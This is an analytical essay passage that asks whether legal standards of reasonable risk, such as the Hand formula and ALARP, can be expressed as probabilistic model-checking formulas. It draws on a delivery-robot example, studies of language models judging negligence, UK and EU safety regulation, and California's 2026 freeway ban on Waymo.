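Lawyers would call the table a rule and the norm behind it a standard. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives a speed limit of 45 miles per hour as an example of a rule, and a grocery store's duty to take reasonable care in cleaning up spills as an example of a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content courts set afterwards. A rule costs more to draw up but less to apply, so it is worth having for conduct that happens often. Kaplow also pointed out that a rule can be as complicated as a standard, so a table of a thousand errands would still be a rule.

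Robot crossings happen often enough to justify a rule. But this supports the engineer's practice more than it supports the reduction, because somebody has to apply the standard to fill in the table and again when the gate opens.

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett proposed in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that machines could do this work. Lawmakers would state a goal, software would predict what serves it in each situation, and people would receive a simple command when they needed it. Casey and Niblett call these commands microdirectives. The robot's microdirective might be "take the detour", issued a second before it leaves the kerb.

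Software of this kind would cope with the new gate because it can look up travel times. It can't look up its goal in the same way, because minimising total cost and treating pedestrians fairly can call for different routes. Software that predicts what judges would decide needs no stated goal, but it relies on how the judges weigh these aims. It would also have fewer new judgments to learn from once most people followed its commands.

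### Writing down the costs

Storm and similar model checkers extend PCTL with rewards, which are numbers added up along a path that can represent minutes, money or energy. The formula `R≤x [F end]` is true if the expected total by the end of the trip is at most x. If the rewards represent the losses from delay and injury, the expected totals are the ones already calculated in the lunch and blood examples.

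A reward formula can therefore include all three variables of the Hand formula, but x is another fixed threshold. If the trip is for lunch, x must be at least 175 (the detour's total) and below 530 (the slow crossing's total) to allow only the detour. If the trip is for blood, x must be at least 52,000 to allow the fast crossing.

The Hand formula requires the lowest total available, however high that is. Storm can compute this minimum with the query `Rmin=? [F end]`, which returns a number instead of "true" or "false". A robot that follows the policy that achieves this minimum does what the Hand formula requires, but the engineer has replaced the bound with an optimisation.

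With multi-objective queries, the engineer can postpone deciding how much delay to accept to prevent an injury. The queries keep minutes and injuries separate and return the combinations that a single policy can achieve. (A conjunction of PCTL bounds on an MDP instead holds only if every policy satisfies each bound.) Since the robot can randomise, its best combinations lie on two straight lines, one from the fast crossing to the slow one and the other from the slow crossing to the detour. Preventing one injury takes 2/0.0015, or about 1,333, minutes of delay on the first line and 18/0.0004, or 45,000, on the second.

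| Errand | Minutes of delay that cost as much as one injury | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|
| Blood | 200 | Cross fast |
| Parcel | 10,000 | Cross slowly |
| Lunch | 400,000 | Take the detour |

With blood on board, preventing an injury is worth only 200 minutes, so neither slowing down nor taking the detour reduces the risk enough to justify the time it takes. With the parcel, slowing down is worthwhile but the detour isn't. With lunch, both are worthwhile.

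The two lines are the same for all three errands because they describe only what the robot can do. The verdict depends on the exchange rate between minutes and injuries. Given that rate, the logic can express the rest of the Hand formula. Keating objects that one person saves the time while another may lose a leg, but this objection is about the rate, and no reward operator can resolve it.

### Comparing one policy with another

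After an accident, an operator might argue in its defence that no available alternative was safer at an acceptable cost. A PCTL formula checked on one Markov chain cannot express this claim, because fixing the robot's policy removes the alternatives from the model. On the full MDP, a PCTL bound covers every policy, but it compares each policy's probability with a constant rather than with another policy's probability.

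A hyperproperty is a requirement that relates several executions of a system. Erika Ábrahám and Borzoo Bonakdarpour introduced a logic for probabilistic hyperproperties of Markov chains in *HyperPCTL* (2018). In security, for example, a formula can require a program to have the same probability of terminating from every starting state, so that nobody can learn a secret stored in the starting state by watching how often the program terminates.

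Two papers extended the idea to MDPs. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) added policies to HyperPCTL, and *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) introduced a separate logic called PHL. In both logics, a formula can refer to "some policy" or "every policy" and compare the resulting probabilities.

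One of the examples from Dimitrova and colleagues comes close to the operator's defence. It describes a policy that meets a hard requirement with probability at least c, and whose probability of meeting a softer requirement is within ε of the best that any policy can achieve. If the hard requirement is prompt delivery and the soft one is safety, the formula still compares the robot with policies that are far too slow. To leave those out, an engineer can apply the deadline to the alternatives:

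`∀σ′. ( P(F punctual_σ′) ≥ 0.99 → P(F injury_σ) − P(F injury_σ′) ≤ 0.0001 )`

Here σ is the policy being evaluated, σ′ is any alternative, and "punctual" means delivered by the deadline. The formula is true if no alternative that is punctual at least 99% of the time lowers the probability of injury by more than 0.0001.

| Errand | Deadline | Punctual options | Options for which the formula is true |
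|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch | 40 minutes | all three | the detour |
| Parcel | 15 minutes | both crossings | the slow crossing and the detour |
| Blood | 11 minutes | the fast crossing | all three |

In the parcel example, the formula is false for the fast crossing because the slow crossing is also punctual and lowers the probability of injury by 0.0015. The only safer punctual alternatives to the slow crossing are random mixtures with the detour. A robot could take the detour on up to 0.95% of trips and still be punctual 99% of the time, but this would lower the probability of injury by only about 0.000004. The slow crossing therefore satisfies the formula, but only because of the allowance of 0.0001. In the blood example, the detour satisfies the formula because the formula protects only pedestrians.

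With the same two numbers throughout, this formula distinguishes delivering lunch from delivering blood, which no formula `P≤p [F injury]` can do. It also handles the new gate. A 14-minute detour gets the parcel there on time and lowers the probability of injury by 0.0004, so the formula becomes false for the slow crossing without any change to its numbers. Unlike the table of thresholds, the formula includes part of the reason for the verdict.

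The rest of the reason is that an engineer who set the deadline at 11 minutes for blood and 40 for lunch had already decided how much delay each recipient should accept for the sake of pedestrians. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Rewards* (Wilke, Dobe and colleagues, 2022) extends HyperPCTL so that formulas can also compare accumulated quantities. The engineer could then drop the deadline and require that no alternative has a lower expected total of delay and harm. This requirement expresses the Hand formula as a true-or-false statement without a threshold, but the engineer must again choose an exchange rate between delay and harm.

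### What a computer can check

Comparisons are harder to check than bounds. To check a PCTL bound on an MDP, a program needs to consider only the finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state, because one of them always gives the maximum probability and another the minimum. A comparison, however, can depend on probabilities between these two.

Ábrahám and colleagues give an example in which an agent in one state can either go to a goal or stay put, and they ask whether any policy reaches the goal with probability exactly 0.5. Always going gives 1, and always staying gives 0. Tossing a new coin at every step also gives 1, because the agent eventually goes. To get 0.5, the agent has to toss a coin once and remember the result. There are infinitely many policies with memory, and both 2020 papers prove that no algorithm can decide every formula in their logics once such policies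 are allowed.

| Question | Policies considered | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is a given HyperPCTL formula true? | all | undecidable |
| The same, for formulas with a single "there is a policy" | one definite action per state | NP-complete |
| Can a policy make two events equally probable? | all | polynomial time |
| The same | one definite action per state | NP-complete |
| Can a policy make the probabilities of several events add up to at least 1? | all | PSPACE-hard |

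Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and PSPACE-hard problems are at least as difficult. The last three rows come from *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) and its 2026 extension. They concern events of the form "the system reaches one of these states".

The equality question is harder when policies can't randomise, even though fewer policies are available. If one policy makes the first event more probable and another makes the second more probable, some random mixture of the two policies makes the events equally probable. An engineer who wanted two street vendors to bear the same risk could find a suitable policy this way. Without randomisation, the program has to search for a single policy that makes the two probabilities equal.

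To deal with undecidability, Dimitrova and colleagues use two procedures, which together settle some formulas but not all. The first tries to prove that a formula holds for every combination of policies by giving the policies more information than they would really have. If the formula holds even then, it holds in general. The second looks for counterexamples among policies with limited memory.

The footpath formula is much easier to check than these results might suggest. Once the engineer knows the robot's own policy, its injury probability is a known number, which is 0.002 for the fast crossing. The formula is then false if some policy is punctual with probability at least 0.99 and causes an injury with probability below 0.0019. Checking this is an ordinary two-objective query. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) handles such conjunctions and more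 general ones, with a running time that grows exponentially only in the number of different sets of target states. Here there are two, "punctual" and "injury". Limited computing power is therefore not a good reason to check a fixed bound when the norm requires a comparison.

### Did the robot impose the risk?

Suppose the footpath has a broken paving stone, and somebody stumbles on it and gets hurt with probability 0.0008 during each trip, whatever the robot does. If the label "injury" covers every injury on the path, the slow crossing's probability of injury rises to about 0.0013 and violates the bound of 0.001, though the robot adds only about 0.0005. The norm concerns risks that one party *imposes* on another. So far the modeller has excluded other risks by hand, by applying the label only to injuries that the robot causes.

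Baier, Funke and colleagues (2022), in *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, define causes inside the model. They build on an old idea from philosophy, that a cause comes before its effect and makes it more probable. In outline, a set of states C is a cause of an effect E if

P(F E | F C) > P(F E)

under every policy that can reach C. The left-hand side is the probability of the effect given that the system passes through C. Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022), in *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, extend the definition from states to longer patterns of events. They also measure how good a cause is, for instance by its recall, the share of cases of the effect in which the cause came first. An engineer could use this to pick out the robot's states that tend to precede injuries, without deciding in advance which ones matter.

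But a state can precede injuries without causing them. The robot in the earlier example meets a dense crowd on 1% of its trips and has a 0.05 probability of injuring someone if it drives on. Suppose that sounding a horn in the crowd lowers this probability to 0.02. That is still higher than the probability over all trips, which is at most 0.0005 whatever the policy. Sounding the horn therefore satisfies the inequality and counts as a cause of injury, although the crowd leads to both the horn and the injuries, and the horn prevents three in every five injuries.

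Comparing policies avoids this mistake. In another example from Dimitrova and colleagues, a car on a highway may enter the opposite lane while another car is approaching. The formula is true if there are two policies that differ only in this manoeuvre and an accident is more probable under the one that includes it. If the engineer compares two robots that differ only in using the horn, the one that uses it is safer. This resembles the reasoning in *Carroll Towing*, where the owner did not pay for the collision because a bargee on board could not have prevented it. But one pair of policies is enough to satisfy the formula, so a manoeuvre that is dangerous only when the driver is otherwise reckless would also qualify. To rule that out, the engineer would have to specify the rest of the driving.

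The engineer also has to choose the alternative to compare with. The slow crossing adds 0.0005 to the probability of injury compared with a parked robot. If the alternative is a courier on a bicycle who would injure someone with probability 0.003, even the fast crossing lowers the probability. The logic allows either baseline. The operator would presumably prefer the courier, while a pedestrian who thinks customers could walk to collect their lunch would prefer the parked robot.

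### Leaving "reasonable" to a learned judge

Rather than choose exchange rates, deadlines and baselines, an engineer could train a program to recognise reasonable conduct. Its verdicts would become a label, and the requirement would shrink to

`P≥1 [G reasonable]`

Language models are obvious candidates for the judge because they have learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people criticise and excuse one another. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated an experiment by Christopher Jaeger to test whether language models judge negligence as ordinary people do. Jaeger's participants read about four accidents in which somebody had failed to take a precaution. He varied whether 90% or 10% of people take that precaution, and whether it was worth its cost. Participants' verdicts, combined with their confidence in them, gave a negligence score on a 21-point scale.

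Arbel gave the same cases to seven models. Each model answered as 99 invented people, with details such as age, income and politics, and also without a role, for a total of 5,544 planned responses. Arbel ran each case in a fresh session so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

| Change in the case | Effect on people's scores | Effect on models' scores, with roles |
|---|---|---|
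| Most people take the precaution | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | +1.11 (not statistically significant) | +4.41 |

The models ranked the two factors in the same order as people did but exaggerated the effect of both. Without the invented roles, the effect of cost was even larger, at 6.75 points. Arbel concludes that models are better at showing what tends to matter to people than how much it matters. This is a serious limitation when using them to judge risk, because the choice between a slow crossing and a detour depends on how much each factor matters.

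The human result is also a problem for the whole enterprise, because Jaeger's participants cared a great deal about what other people do and hardly at all about the cost of precautions, on which the Hand formula depends. A judge trained to agree with them would tend to approve the fast crossing if most robots crossed fast. If one company operated nearly all the robots, its policy would set the custom by which the judge assessed it. Learned Hand refused to let an industry set its own standard this way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Arbel quotes, he wrote that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence but is never strictly the measure of it. Arbel therefore thinks simulated people are least suitable as arbiters where the law's test is normative, as the Hand formula is, and more useful where the test depends on what ordinary people actually understand.

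A larger comparison raises doubts about how well the models judge quantities. Patel and colleagues asked 500 people and 26 models about 25 amounts, such as the length of a police traffic stop. About half the people gave a reasonable amount, as the models did, and the rest gave an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but on 20 of the 25 questions their spread differed significantly from people's, usually because it was much narrower. For example, most models answered 24 when asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home, which turned a standard back into a rule.

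People's median answer was that a car manufacturer should spend 15% of profits on additional safety features, while the models' median was 5%. A regulator who relied on the models would accept a third of the safety spending that people consider reasonable. The questions gave almost no context, so models might do better with a full description of a case. But the models' answers were also slightly closer to those of older, white, male and more educated respondents than to those of other groups, which is a concern if the people at risk on the footpath are mostly schoolchildren.

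The formula `P≥1 [G reasonable]` stays the same whichever judge the engineer chooses. One judge might approve the slow crossing with lunch on board and another might reject it, and the model checker would give a correct result in both cases. The norm is therefore in the labels, and the formula only requires the robot to stay in states the judge has approved.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, has a simulated delivery robot learn norms from feedback. The robot has to cross a narrow bridge, where it may knock people into the river or find somebody already drowning. When it ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" gives feedback that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds a rule linking the presence of a drowning person to a duty to attempt a rescue. Later feedback teaches it which duty comes first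 when it can't fulfil both. The rules are easier to inspect than a neural network's verdicts because anyone can read them. In the experiments, however, the moral judge was a rule-based program, so the robot was learning rules that a programmer had already written.

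## Numerical limits and judgement in safety regulation

Safety regulators do the job the learned judge was meant to do. They decide whether a mine, a chemical plant or a driverless car is safe enough, often under laws that use a phrase such as "unreasonable risk" without giving a number. If the norm reduces to a probability bound anywhere, it is likely to do so in safety regulation, because regulators also have accident statistics and the power to set limits.

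### A coal mine and a pair of scales

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner's widow sued the public body that ran Britain's coal mines after part of an underground roadway collapsed on her husband as he walked along it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of such roads secure unless they could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. According to the Barbados Ministry of Labour's *Reasonably Practicable*, the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much.

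Lord Justice Asquith compared the test to a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The Board had not shown this, so the widow won. British regulators now describe the same duty as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

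The test resembles the Hand formula with extra weight on safety. Suppose 500 miners each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death per year, and better roof supports would halve it. The supports would prevent 0.025 deaths a year on average. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, which makes the supports worth £25,000 a year. Under the Hand formula, the mine owner must install them only if they cost less than that. Under *Edwards*, an owner who refused to spend £40,000 would probably lose, while one who refused to spend £2.5 million would have a good defence. Asquith didn't say how many times the benefit the cost must be, so a court has to decide where between these figures the disproportion becomes gross.

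### Two limits with balancing between them

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) combines the balancing test with limits on each person's annual risk of death.

| Annual risk of death | HSE's name for it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | The activity must change or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
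| Between the limits | Tolerable | The operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | HSE doesn't usually ask for more, but the duty to take reasonably practicable precautions remains |

The upper limits look like the ceiling version of reduction. If one step of the model is a day, the limit for a member of the public i is

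`P≤0.0001 [F≤365 deathᵢ]`

HSE has made several choices that the norm left to the engineer. It specifies death as the harm, sets the time horizon at one year, and applies the bound to each person separately.

These choices matter for the delivery robot. Suppose it makes 1,000 slow crossings a year and one injury in a hundred is fatal. A street vendor who bears all the risk has a 1-in-200 chance of being killed in a year, which is fifty times the limit. If a crowd of a thousand shares the risk of each crossing equally, a commuter who is present for 200 of the crossings has a one-in-a-million chance, which is the bottom of the tolerable range.

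HSE's scheme resembles the one that Gilles finds in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, except that HSE has adopted the upper threshold. However, HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries are already well below them. In 1999–2000, the annual death rate was 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 388,565 in services. Both rates fall in the range where the operator has to balance risks against precautions, as it would when deciding on the roof supports in the coal mine.

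HSE calls the limits guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. An activity above the upper limit may continue for exceptional reasons, and an operator below the lower limit may still have to take a cheap precaution. Meeting the bound is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for conduct to be permissible.

A low average risk does not always make enforcement unnecessary, as gas heating shows. From 1994 to 1999, the public's annual risk of death from gas was 1 in 1,510,000, below the lower limit. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks to save money, which put their tenants at greater risk. The average included everyone in Great Britain, most of whom had no such landlord. Even an accurate figure for each tenant would not have excused a landlord for skipping the check to save a small sum.

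Some of the limits also come from earlier decisions. HSE regards an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 per year. This limit is based on a decision about the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on their risks, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE then applied that decision as a standard for other sites. An engineer could fill in the table of errands in a similar way, using cases already decided.

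HSE uses separate criteria when somebody proposes new houses near a chemical plant, because refusing permission costs relatively little, while making an existing development safer can be very expensive. In a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, it also noted that other industries were adopting its approach but not always the same limits, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

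### What counts as unreasonable on the road

ISO 26262, the international standard on electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. It defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable "in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition contains no probability. An engineer who follows it has to find out what the context is and what society accepts, and both can change while the car's failure rate stays the same.

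Regulators of automated driving judge whether a risk is unreasonable by comparison with a human driver, rather than by society's moral concepts. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers cars that need no such person. Under both, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level of risk to occupants and other road users is higher than in a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, point out that neither regulation defines risk. Under the UN regulation, a manufacturer could compare accident statistics, rule violations or changes in traffic flow. The EU regulation is clearer that preventing death and injury comes first.

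A note in the EU regulation suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, derived from accident data for existing vehicles. But the manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk, so the number is only one way of meeting the standard. Establishing such a rate with 95% confidence from driving data alone would take about 30 million hours without a death.

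Germany's rules for automated cars set conflicting risk thresholds. Nolte and colleagues found a provision that requires authorities to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb. Taken literally, this sets the threshold at zero, and no car could keep its permit. Another provision allows the general level of risk typical of local traffic, and an annex calls for evidence that the automated car is safer than a human-driven one. A manufacturer could satisfy the provision on local traffic and fail the other two. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids this contradiction by requiring an "acceptably safe standard", at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers, and leaving a minister to set out the principles.

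### Safer than people, on average

Engineers call one version of the comparison a positive risk balance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines it as a lower risk of injuries and deaths than with a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle. To estimate the risk, an engineer multiplies how often each driving scenario occurs by the probability of a crash in that scenario and the severity of the crash, then adds up the results.

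*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) turns the requirement into an inequality for each level of injury x:

`k × rate_system(x) < rate_human(x)`

With k = 1, the system's rate only has to be lower than that of human drivers. With k = 2, it has to be less than half of theirs. The calculation excludes collisions that other road users cause through misconduct and that the system could not have prevented.

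Unlike a fixed threshold, this requirement becomes stricter as human drivers improve. It also fits the view that a new technology should not make the roads more dangerous. However, it translates the norm imperfectly in three ways.

Average safety can improve while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians in an area each year, and automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 50, so the balance is positive, but the risk to pedestrians would rise by 50%. Most pedestrians would not accept the benefit to car occupants as a good enough reason for that increase.

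The result also depends on which human drivers the automated car is compared with. If drivers overall cause four injury crashes per million miles and careful, sober ones cause two, an automated car that causes three has a positive risk balance against the average driver but is still worse than the competent and careful driver in the UN and EU definitions. The same difficulty arises in choosing between a parked robot and a reckless cyclist as the baseline for a delivery.

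A manufacturer can also achieve a positive balance without taking cheap precautions. If a software change that cost almost nothing could prevent half of its remaining crashes, leaving the change out would be unreasonable however badly people drive. *Edwards* would require the change even if the inequality already held.

### Twelve criteria and a board

The robotaxi company Waymo has to make this decision each time it releases new driving software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses.

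| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Form of the test |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | Completed analyses, with risk targets |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it would do | Risk assessment |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each engineering requirement | Pass or fail, then a review of failures |
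| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start | Score against a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | Rate against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slowing | Rates against targets |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Scores and rates, plus a review of selected events |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and others | Qualitative analysis, informed by rates |
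| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury | Coverage, predicted performance and a qualitative judgement |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, by their worst plausible result | Resolution of every relevant bug |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Likelihood and severity, with deadlines for fixes |
| Field safety | New problems on the road | Continuous monitoring |

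The most numerical criteria are collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, impeded progress and rules of the road. An engineer could write much of their content as probability bounds if given the targets, which the paper doesn't publish. Even these criteria use different ideas of a human driver. The benchmark for the predicted collision rate is derived from human data, while the model for collision avoidance can be, for example, a driver who is never impaired and always watches the conflict.

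Waymo weighs the twelve results by judgement rather than adding them into one score. The specialists responsible for each method report their findings, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Favarò and colleagues call this a "qualitative aggregation" of the remaining risk, and say that a fully quantitative total is not currently achievable for so many different sources of harm. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and a failure on one indicator seldom decides the outcome. But a single event can block or restrict a deployment, and has done so.

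A conjunction of PCTL bounds would therefore misdescribe the procedure. The Board might allow a release that narrowly missed one target, which the conjunction would forbid. The Board might also refuse a release after an alarming event even if it met every numerical target, in which case the conjunction would permit it.

The Board can also approve a release on conditions. It can exclude driving in dense fog, limit the release to part of the fleet at first, or cap the miles driven in a particular city. A cap on miles limits the total risk, which a cap on crashes per mile does not. In Los Angeles, Waymo's crashes tripled in a year as the fleet grew, although its crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

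This procedure resembles the norm more closely than any single bound does, but it is much harder for outsiders to check. They don't know the targets or how much weight the Board gives to a near miss with a cyclist, and the Board is part of the company that profits from the release. Waymo fixes its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust them to suit a result. But a pedestrian has to take that on trust, whereas anyone could compare a published limit with published accident figures.

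### Eleven cars in closed lanes

California's rules of April 2026 use the same phrase in the test for a permit. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, explains that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must find that a system does not pose "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury" before companies can deploy it. The rules don't define the phrase. Their numerical requirements, such as a minimum of 100,000 test miles for an ordinary driverless car, measure how much testing a company has done. Even 100,000 miles without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below about 30 per million miles.

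Waymo had far better evidence than that. In September 2026 it reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

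On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways.

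Similar incidents had occurred in May, and Waymo had paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the DMV's view that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it also suspended freeway rides in other states. Later in November it announced a recall of about 4,500 cars. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October, three of them on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to reduce its cars' exposure to closures.

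The 82% figure and the ban are compatible because a rare type of dangerous driving hardly affects an average. Suppose a robotaxi encounters a closure once every 100,000 miles, always drives in, and injures a worker one time in a hundred. That would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's rate of about 0.7. The reduction compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to about 79%.

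The benefit and the danger also fall on different people, so fewer crashes on city streets don't justify endangering road workers by driving through the cones. Letting a car enter a closure benefits hardly anyone, so even a small risk to the workers is hard to justify, as with the oil spill in Sydney Harbour. The DMV judged the danger from the conduct and the place, and acted without waiting for an injury.

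The case doesn't show that Waymo's aggregate figures are wrong or that regulators should ignore them. The DMV left the much larger service on city streets running, and Waymo still provides more than half a million trips there each week. The absence of injuries in the closures also doesn't prove that the ban made people safer overall. If passengers who would have used Waymo on freeways went in human-driven cars instead, the extra crashes could outweigh the danger to road workers. Finding out would require separate crash rates for freeways, which the figure for all 271 million miles doesn't provide.

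The DMV found an "imminent hazard", which California's rules list as a separate ground for acting against a permit, so it did not rule directly on the phrase "unreasonable risk".

A defender of reduction could reply that the DMV simply applied a bound to a narrower event:

`P≤p [F≤T (in_closure ∧ workers_present)]`

This formula suits the purpose better than a bound on all injuries, and a company could usefully test its software against it. But the DMV announced no value for p. It said it imposed the ban because the incursions kept recurring, and The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Recurrence after an attempted repair may have mattered only as evidence that the probability was still too high, or also as evidence that the DMV could not yet rely on Waymo's repairs,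 for which the formula has no label.
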